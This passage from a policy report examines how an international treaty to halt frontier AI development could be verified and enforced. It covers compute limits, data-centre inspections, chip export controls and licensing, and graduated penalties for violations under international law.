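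The agreement could lower its thresholds to compensate, but after three years the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to about 0.6, less than a single H100. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

A hidden stock of chips would also become more dangerous over time, because algorithms would improve faster than the chips wore out. Suppose a fifth of the chips fail each year, while algorithms become three times as efficient. After three years, about half the chips would be left, but each would do the work of 27 at the start, so the stock could do nearly 14 times as much work as it originally could.

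Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress, in one step. After a similar discovery, countries might have little time to adjust an agreement. Daley adds that some newer models improve by doing more computation when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not cover.

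Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as computation. Inspectors would approve a medium-sized training run only if it used methods on an agreed list, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, some for secret projects and others for organisations that have declared their work.

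Banning research is harder to verify than limiting chips, because researchers can develop an idea without a large building or much electricity. It also restricts freedom much more. Scher and colleagues admit that a ban would be controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative if the halt is to last for decades.

The ban might not have to work perfectly. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so limits on computation would probably slow progress by themselves. If the necessary computation fell by only a quarter each year, then after three years the 16 chips would still need about 20 months, compared with 54 days at the historical rate. But the AI systems allowed under an agreement might become good enough to do much of the research, which could speed up progress.

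### Checking what a known data centre is doing

An operator can use a declared data centre for forbidden work as well as permitted work, so inspectors would need to know what its chips were doing without learning the operator's secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, which it calls layers.

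| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The chip records what it runs, for confidential analysis | Basic versions exist, but a powerful state might defeat them |
| **Network taps** | Devices copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Mostly a design |
| **Power and other sensors** | Meters help estimate total chip use, for comparison with declared work | Mostly a design, with unsolved technical problems |
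| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff can report violations safely | Ready to start, effectiveness unclear |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Ready to start, effectiveness unclear |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies use spies and intercepted communications | Already in use, effectiveness unclear |

Several layers help because a violator has to get past all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation in time, independently of the others. The three available now, which rely on people, would together have an 87.5 percent chance, and all six would have about 98 percent. In the earlier example, 87.5 percent would be enough to deter a state that expected only a temporary lead, which required 67 percent, but not one that expected permanent dominance, which required 95 percent.

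In practice, the layers would not be fully independent. A hidden data centre would have neither network taps nor inspectors' meters, and a government that frightened its staff into silence would weaken both interviews and whistleblowing. Baker and colleagues also designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The 63 chips in the earlier example are well below that.

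The sensors would support compute accounting, which resembles nuclear safeguards. The operator would declare every job its chips have done, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs to check the declarations. They would then compare the declared total with the amount of computing estimated from the meter readings. If 10,000 chips run for a year and the operator cannot account for even 1 percent of their time, the missing time is enough for about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the draft allows in one training run.

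*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a simpler method, slowing the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, these groups must constantly exchange huge updates to the model's weights, whereas a model answering questions in text sends out far less data. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The chips could still serve customers but would be very inefficient for large training runs, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

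Harack and colleagues propose a way to examine the code and data without exposing them. When a job runs, trusted equipment converts its code and data into a short string of characters that would change if the code or data did. The inspectors keep the string but can't work out the contents from it. Later, the operator loads the code and data into a neutral data centre that both countries helped build and guard. If they produce the same string, the inspectors know they are the originals. Software that both countries have approved then checks whether the job broke the rules and reports only the answer.

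No such neutral data centre exists, but *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated something similar on a small scale. They inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data, using confidential computing, a security feature already present in some of Nvidia's chips. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but says "it might be foolhardy to bet against" the United States or China if either tried to break it.

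New security features in chips would take years to design and install, and they would be difficult to trust because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A Chinese inspector might reasonably doubt a feature that an American company had built. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices outside the chip, which the two countries could make together in older, less secretive factories. They think such devices might take only months of concentrated work. They judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

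AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about detecting cheating today. It argues that inspectors working alongside staff could make a secret training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air-traffic control. Scher and Thiergart partly agree. They say most technical methods need years of development, but inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras.

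The disagreement is largely about how much access governments would allow. With enough access, inspectors need little new technology, and under Scher and colleagues' draft they could order the shutdown of any chips they were unable to check. That would be reliable but expensive, because data centres do a lot of permitted work. The analogy with air-traffic control also works only for known data centres, since a hidden one would be more like a plane taking off from an airfield unknown to the controllers.

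### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

Better technology should make an agreement easier to reach by making each side more confident that the other is complying, but Daley argues that it could also make one harder to reach. Inspections can reveal secrets as well as violations, as Coe and Vaynman point out, and Daley adds that AI is making it easier to extract secrets from inspection data.

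He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. To check the declarations, each country needs records of how the other uses its chips. Those records might also reveal how often a company runs experiments, which sites do military work, or how quickly the country could gather its chips in a crisis. AI can reveal still more by combining the records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A country also has to worry about what its rival might learn from stored records in ten years, with better software.

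Governments that fear this hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether they are complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which would expose more secrets and increase the fear. Daley writes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement."

Better technology can make China more or less willing to join an agreement, depending on whether it does more to reduce the data inspectors need or to increase what they can learn from it. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 to China, and the secrets exposed by its chip records would do it 60 in harm, so it joins. If new software lets the United States learn twice as much from the same records, the harm rises to 120 and China refuses, even though the records are now better evidence of its compliance. If the software also lets the United States check compliance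 with half the records, the harm falls back to 60 and China is willing to join again.

During the test-ban talks, domestic opponents used technical doubts to argue against a complete ban. A country could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents assumed that it would work well and treated any remaining chance of cheating as unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out. Daley expects similar arguments about compute thresholds, because an opponent can always describe another way to cheat.

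Daley's first remedy, which he calls filterability, is that the inspection system itself should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the inspected country check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The country would then not have to rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore whatever else they see. Harack's neutral data centre has the same aim. He notes that software, unlike a human inspector, can delete the information it has examined.

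This would deal with part of the problem. Daley says that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but that nobody has shown it can be done for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Even with a perfect system, a country could combine the answers it gets with intelligence from other sources.

His other remedies concern the politics. Experts whom both sides trust would test suggested ways of cheating and publish how likely each was to succeed, without explaining how to do it. This would make it harder for opponents to present every hypothetical trick as fatal. The two countries would also test monitoring equipment together before either committed to a negotiating position.

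Joint testing has a precedent in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out methods that later became part of the treaty's verification system. That would be far too long for AI if the necessary computation keeps falling by two-thirds every year, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests that experts could repeat as the technology changed. Laboratories and universities could begin these unofficially, before their governments agreed to any limits.

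## Could control of chips and markets make joining an AI agreement pay?

Inspectors can check only the countries that let them in, so an AI agreement would also have to attract members. The Montreal Protocol did this partly by banning trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out. A similar ban might work better for AI chips, because very few companies can make them.

### Who makes the chips

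Factories need extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features on advanced chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that do this. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep an AI processor busy. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that with so few suppliers, governments could even stop production if they had to.

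Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the supply of AI chips with that of nuclear technology. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. The most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so a ban could exclude phones and ordinary computers. These chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

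A country outside the Montreal Protocol could build its own CFC factories, as India planned to, whereas a country cut off from AI chips would have to reproduce a supply chain that took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

### Closing trade to countries without rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard, for example by licensing training runs above 10^24 FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to sell chips to uncertified ones or import AI-dependent goods from them. Countries that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

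Members could make these trade bans a condition of certification, so that a government that kept trading with outsiders would risk losing its own certificate. Governments usually have to organise to punish a violator, which each would rather leave to others, but this rule would make punishment the default unless they organised to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede, however, that if a country with a large market left, others might follow, and the stricter version of the agreement could collapse.

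The ban on selling chips would be much easier to enforce than the ban on imports. A customs officer can recognise a crate of chips but can't tell whether a foreign company used unlicensed AI to design a car. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had the same problem with circuit boards cleaned in CFC solvents, and gave up on restricting the boards.

The proposal also leaves out military AI, because Trager and colleagues expect agreement on it to take longer. The rules would therefore not cover a secret government project, the kind of cheating other states would fear most.

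### Chips in return for safeguards

Other proposals emphasize what members would gain. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggests a bargain loosely based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and cloud computing from countries that refused to take part. Belfield's version, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let a country import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency found that it was complying with agreed safeguards. A country that lost access could regain it by complying again.

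The benefits could include cash, computing capacity or cheap use of AI models. Some proposals would go further and put the most powerful systems in a joint laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one that would allow models above 10^24 FLOP only in a multinational consortium. Members could then all use systems that none of them was allowed to build alone.

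O'Keefe warns that a country might accept its share of chips and models, then leave the agreement and keep them. India similarly misused its Canadian reactor. Members could reduce this risk by keeping the models in their own data centres and letting other countries use them over the internet, since they could then end access within minutes. But that would make the offer less attractive, because a government that ran its hospitals or tax office on a borrowed model would worry about losing it in an unrelated dispute.

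Cutting a country off from advanced chips puts less pressure on it to join an agreement if it can get substitutes. Suppose the chips are worth 100 a year to a country, and joining would mean losing 40 to inspections and forgone AI work. With no other source of chips, it would lose 100 by staying out, so it joins. But if it can make or buy substitutes that do 70 percent as much, it would lose only 30, so it stays out. In this example, the country stays out whenever the substitutes are more than 60 percent as good.

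China could make such substitutes for other countries as well as for itself. O'Keefe expects China to offer AI technology with fewer conditions attached, and anyone can already download capable models for free. An agreement without China would therefore have less leverage over other countries.

### Chips that need permission to run

An embargo stops new deliveries but leaves a violator with the chips it already has. Suppose a country owns 100,000 chips and can use them to build a forbidden system within a year. If the agreement's members stop selling to it on the day it starts, it gets no new chips but can still finish the system. A chip embargo is therefore better at getting countries to join than at stopping one that is close to finishing a forbidden system.

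Some proposals would deal with this by designing chips that stop working unless someone renews their permission. Under offline licensing, a chip's built-in software lets it run for a fixed time or number of operations. The chip then needs a new licence signed with a secret digital key, and it can check the signature without an internet connection. If a country broke the agreement, the keyholder would stop issuing licences for its chips.

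Licences would have to be short. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips with 30 days left on their licences could do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 13 times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Licensing a set number of operations would be safer than licensing a set number of days.

Several states could also share control of the chips. If a chip's licence needed signatures from the United States, China and a neutral country, any one of them could halt the chip's use by refusing to sign, even if the others objected, much as one state could restore sanctions under the snapback in the Iran deal. Unlike those sanctions, this punishment would not need other governments to enforce it, because the chips would stop working when their licences expired.

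The same power would let a keyholder shut down another country's data centres to win a trade dispute. Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent that, but then two friendly states could keep renewing each other's licences while one of them cheated. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems likely to let the other switch off its AI industry unless both are very afraid of losing control of AI. A government that physically held the chips might also find a way around the lock.

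Location checks are simpler and closer to being ready for use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the reply must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine near the server reply for it.

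| Mechanism | What it could do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| **Location checks** | Reveal that a chip has left its declared region | Nvidia has tracking technology and plans to require it at some foreign cloud companies |
| **Expiring licences** | Stop chips after a violation | Proposed |
| **Keys held by several states** | Let one state halt use without the others' consent | Proposed |

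Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced its tracking requirement in late November 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In March its industry association had called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

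The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the requirement, complains that the industry wants proof that tracking works worldwide before anyone has to use it. The complaint about delay is reasonable, but even a worldwide trial with cooperative customers would not show that tracking works against a government that has months to tamper with the chips.

### What Congress may require

The Chip Security Act would make chip companies track advanced chips sold abroad and report suspected diversion. But Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and would count periodic audits at the buyer's premises as a security mechanism. A buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand.

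Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared the bill and two others for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

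None of this is treaty enforcement. The Chip Security Act would help the United States locate chips, which an AI agreement would also require, but not find out what they are computing.

### What US export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the nearest thing to a test of the chip embargo that the proposals rely on, although their purpose is to keep China behind rather than to get it to accept a limit.

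The controls seem to have kept China short of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that put China's share of the world's frontier AI chips at only about 5.5 percent, or 1.12 million of 20.2 million. The true share is probably higher, because some chips have no known owner and Chinese companies also use chips in other countries.

Smuggling is one reason. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100s at 2025 prices, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, which is a hundred times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Smuggling on this scale might matter little to American companies competing with Chinese ones, but it would be disastrous for an agreement meant to prevent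 even one forbidden run.

Chinese companies, which could not buy the best American chips, also rented time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

The United States restricted this in November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s. They also need one for most shipments to those four countries and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The rule may keep Chinese companies from training the largest models abroad. But 750 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 31 days, so the rule would not be enough to enforce a limit as low as the one Scher and colleagues want.

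### The chips that China turned away

The United States also tried selling China some of the chips. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The rule, issued in January, capped shipments at half the number sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The chips also had to pass tests in the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff on them.

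China's government then restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. By November about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the previous quarter, but on 17 November it announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them.

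This is discouraging for an AI agreement, because a threat to withhold chips has little force against a government that is already turning them away. Beijing might accept a better offer, since the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips and the United States could stop the sales at any time. But Beijing passed up much of the computing power it could have gained quickly because it wanted to protect its own chipmakers.

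Chinese companies seem to have wanted the chips more than their government did. They spent billions on a fairly old design despite the tariff and official discouragement, which suggests Chinese chipmakers could not meet their needs. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, estimated that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three times as many H200s were later stuck in Hong Kong. Huawei has probably expanded since then, but Chinese factories still lack ASML's best machines. They print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips.

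### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. He said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but the argument is plausible. Export controls guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers because Chinese companies can no longer buy the best American chips, just as the Montreal Protocol guaranteed buyers for CFC substitutes.

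Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and would have built one anyway. They can also cite Beijing's response to the H200. If selling chips to China kept it dependent on American suppliers, Beijing should have welcomed them, but it protected its own industry both when the United States restricted sales and when it allowed them. Huang's supporters could answer that Beijing had learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American chips, and the evidence does not rule this out.

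Controls on chips encourage Chinese self-sufficiency, but controls on chipmaking equipment slow it, because a guaranteed market is of limited use to a chipmaker that can't buy the machines to supply it. The equipment controls have gaps, and ASML still expected about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Belfield thought in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". If it takes 20 years, chips could help to enforce an AI agreement for most of that time, but if it takes five, they might stop being useful soon after the negotiations ended.

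### Why the threat works best on third countries

Most countries can't make advanced chips and have no prospect of doing so. The United States already uses that dependence to put pressure on them. Under the November rule, it can use import restrictions and trade blacklists against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors under an AI agreement would want much the same information. Malaysia may have had its own reasons for requiring disclosure, but it also risked losing a large data-centre industry.

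China has less to lose from exclusion because it makes some chips of its own and has already lost access to the best foreign ones. O'Keefe accepts that his plan would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and were not a member.

The United States depends on foreign suppliers too, since TSMC makes most of America's AI chips in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle cut the United States off if it broke an AI agreement, but both rely on US military protection, and Taiwan could hardly risk losing it. So the chip supply gives other states almost no way to enforce an agreement against the country with the most advanced AI.

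### Can the same controls serve rivalry and a treaty?

The Montreal Protocol gave outsiders a way to escape its trade bans. China has no such option under the American chip controls, because the United States would not be obliged to lift them however much China limited its AI development. Like the restored UN sanctions on Iran, the controls therefore give their target no extra reason to hold back.

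American experts have proposed conditions on third countries' access to chips, but often with the same rivalry in mind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips to "cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wanted safeguards on data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to stop those countries from overtaking the United States in computing power. If governments see safeguards as a way to preserve the American lead, they may be less willing to accept them in a treaty.

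Belfield replies that a treaty would improve China's position. The existing controls deny it the best chips indefinitely, while his agreement would let it buy them once inspectors confirmed it was complying. Beijing could find that offer attractive if it believed it. But the United States would have to keep selling chips to a rival as long as that rival complied, and the AI Overwatch Act would make it harder for a future president to loosen the restrictions. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures in response to the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

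## What graduated response could an AI treaty prescribe for a violation?

A chip embargo cannot stop a country that already has enough chips, so an AI agreement would also need other ways to respond to a violation. A graduated response sets these out in advance and becomes more severe if the violation continues.

Scher and colleagues included a graduated response in the draft agreement they published in November 2025. A council would run the agreement. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it could act. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could move quickly. A technical body under the council would coordinate monitoring.

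### From a question to an air strike

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Request for an explanation** | Any member | Reply within 5 days |
| **Challenge inspection** | The council | No deadline for the decision, then access within 24 hours |
| **Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, call for sanctions** | The council | No deadline |
| **Sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes** | Any member | No deadline, and the council reviews the action afterwards |

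A member that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused state must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer is unconvincing, the accuser can ask the council to examine the evidence or send inspectors. The council can then impose penalties or recommend the measures in the last row of the table, which the draft calls Protective Actions.

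A member can also take Protective Actions without asking the council. It needs only "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. Except in an emergency, it has to try milder measures first, such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, use no more force than necessary and stop once the threat is gone. It may not annex territory or use the violation as a pretext for overthrowing the government.

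The draft doesn't match penalties to violations, so a government could not predict the penalty for a small breach. One definition makes this worse by counting any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, for which the draft allows force. That would include a company training a model with twice the permitted computation, which is about half of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Bombing the company's data centre would still be disproportionate, but each government would make that judgment for itself.

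### An undeclared cluster

Suppose American satellites spot an unusually large cooling plant in Country C, a member state without a seat on the council. Analysts suspect that it cools 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents. The United States asks for an explanation, and on day 5 Country C replies that the building is a cold store for food.

The United States then asks for an inspection. China has to agree, which takes, say, two days. Country C must open the site within 24 hours, so inspectors arrive on day 8. Meanwhile, foreign officials can watch the building and search vehicles that leave it. This would make it hard to remove 10,000 chips, but Country C could send a trained model abroad in minutes. The inspectors need two days and the council another four, so on day 14 the council orders Country C to surrender the chips.

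Two weeks is fast for diplomacy, but at the speed assumed earlier the cluster could reach the draft's training limit in 2.3 days. Even if the council decided instantly, the five days for a reply and one day for access would total six days, enough time for about 3,900 chips to reach the limit.

A single run at the limit would not produce superintelligence, so the breakout time is a better measure. Nobody knows how long it is. If it is four months, and outsiders need six months on average to find a secret site, they have a 49 percent chance of finding it in time. If the response takes two weeks, they have to find the site two weeks sooner, and their chance of stopping the project falls to 45 percent. If the response takes three months, the chance falls to 15 percent.

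The short deadlines are therefore useful if the last step stops the project. If Country C refuses to surrender the chips, the council can call for sanctions, but these usually work slowly. The UN sanctions on Iran took nine years to produce a deal. With a breakout time of four months, the members might have to choose between using force and letting the project finish.

The procedure works much less well if the suspicious building is in China. As a council member, China could block both the inspection and a finding that it had broken the agreement. The United States could do the same for a site in Nevada. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop them within 12 hours. Their draft instead requires both council members to agree before an inspection can go ahead.

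The graduated response is weakest against the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. If one accused the other, they would have no joint step between asking for an explanation and acting alone. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

### Other ways to judge a violation

A larger council could overrule the accused country. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. Its penalties and exit rules are almost identical, but its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority can order an inspection and no member has a veto, so if all 15 voted, eight could send inspectors to China over its objections.

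A majority vote could not force China to admit inspectors. But a refusal would itself be a violation, and a ruling by eight or more countries might persuade others to join in sanctions. It would be hard to get the United States and China to accept a council that could outvote them. Scher and colleagues expect powerful countries to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests.

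Negotiators could instead make some penalties automatic, like the return of UN sanctions under the Iran deal. For example, chip deliveries might stop whenever a country kept inspectors out for more than 24 hours, and resume only when both council members agreed. The accused country could then no longer veto the penalty. A false accusation would be more disruptive, although a country could end the embargo by letting the inspectors in.

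Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which national AI safety institutes would audit any model above a compute threshold during training. If an institute found the model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that development paused. This could deal with a careless company before one government had to accuse another of violating the treaty.

It would work less well against a government's own secret project. These audits require access to sensitive information, so an institute might be able to examine only models developed in its own country, with the other institutes accepting its results. A government that wanted to cheat could keep the model from its institute or put pressure on the auditors.

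### What international law allows

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, lets states suspend a treaty after a material breach, such as a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a treaty with many members, the others normally have to agree unanimously to suspend it. But a single state can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a secret attempt to build superintelligence would probably be such a breach. The state normally has to give three months' notice but can act sooner in an urgent case.

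Suspending a treaty is the legal form of reciprocity, and it works better for limits on missiles than for limits on superintelligence. The United States could have answered extra Russian warheads with more of its own. If China secretly began to build superintelligence, suspension would free the United States to race China to build it. A government that feared losing control of AI would therefore be threatening a response it considered dangerous to itself.

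States can also use penalties from outside the treaty. They can take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing visas or ending aid. They can go further with countermeasures, in which the injured state deliberately breaks one of its own obligations to the violator, for example by freezing the violating government's assets. The UN's International Law Commission said in 2001 that countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, aim to bring the violator back into compliance, be reversible where possible and involve no force. Remotely pausing the violator's chips might meet these conditions, but a cyberattack that destroyed them probably would not.

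The strongest measures in Scher and colleagues' draft conflict with the UN Charter, which bans the use of force between states. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft asserts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. Many lawyers accept that a state can defend itself against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an armed attack, and any harm might be months or years away. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's preventive raid on Osirak.

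A new treaty cannot give states a right to attack, because their obligations under the UN Charter take priority over those in other treaties. States could argue that each member had consented in advance to strikes on its own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still count once the government objected. The draft also allows force against countries outside the agreement, which would not have consented.

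The Security Council could make both sanctions and force legal. This might work against a small country if the United States and China agreed and no other permanent member used its veto. Scher and colleagues point out that the council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the United States and China could each veto any measure against itself. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only from votes on proposals for settling it peacefully.

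### Leaving instead of cheating

A government could also withdraw from the agreement before it starts the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues propose letting a member leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During those 12 months, it would have to hand over or disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining members could still use force against it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond anything they found in earlier treaties.

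A government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would have no use for this exit. It would be more likely to cheat in secret, or to announce its departure and keep the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger precautions. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or they could keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if either country left the treaty.

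Finke would make it easier to leave the agreement. He assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, so great powers would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. He thinks a government is more likely to cheat if it believes it has given up too much sovereignty. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

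A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke based this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Construction can take as little as four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free to respond by the time it finished. Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

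A four-month notice period would also limit what a defector gained by leaving. Suppose a member that owns 100,000 H100-equivalents gives notice. It is free after about 120 days and can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP 23 days later. A rival that gives notice a week after the first member is bound for only a week longer. A secret project might gain a lead of many months, but an open exit gives rivals time to follow. The notice period therefore reduces *G*, the gain from defecting, though it may also set off the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

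A state can use the notice period before withdrawing from a treaty to prepare. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and required two years' notice to withdraw. Japan gave notice in December 1934, when its navy was already designing ships almost twice that size. It began building the first of them, the *Yamato*, in November 1937, ten months after the limits lapsed. A country leaving an AI agreement could spend its notice period building data centres and collecting training data, unless the agreement banned that as well.

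Leaving out the exit clause would not entirely prevent withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention, a state usually can't leave a treaty that has no such clause, but it can argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed since it joined. Finke thinks the most likely such argument is that an outsider has gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

### Would governments carry out the penalties?

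Great powers have often let each other's violations pass, as the United States and Britain did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Severe sanctions between China and the United States would also harm both economies, because the two countries trade so much.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept their agreement, but they argue that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to enforce it, since even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate them. Leaders who were that worried would be more willing to punish violations, but they would also have less reason to cheat. The penalties are meant for governments that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence. To deter such a government, they would have to be backed by a rival that it believed was frightened enough to accept the losses that come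 with punishing it.

The threat of a moderate penalty might be more credible than the threat of a severe one. Members could withhold chips or access to shared AI systems from a violator, much as the United States withheld agreement on the START treaty over the Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar. But that dispute took six years to settle.

False alarms are another danger, because data centres can resemble ordinary buildings. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings with large cooling plants, and five of them hide forbidden clusters. Analysts correctly flag four of the five, but also flag 2 percent of the other buildings, or about 20. If a government bombed every flagged building on satellite evidence, about 20 of its 24 targets would contain no forbidden cluster.

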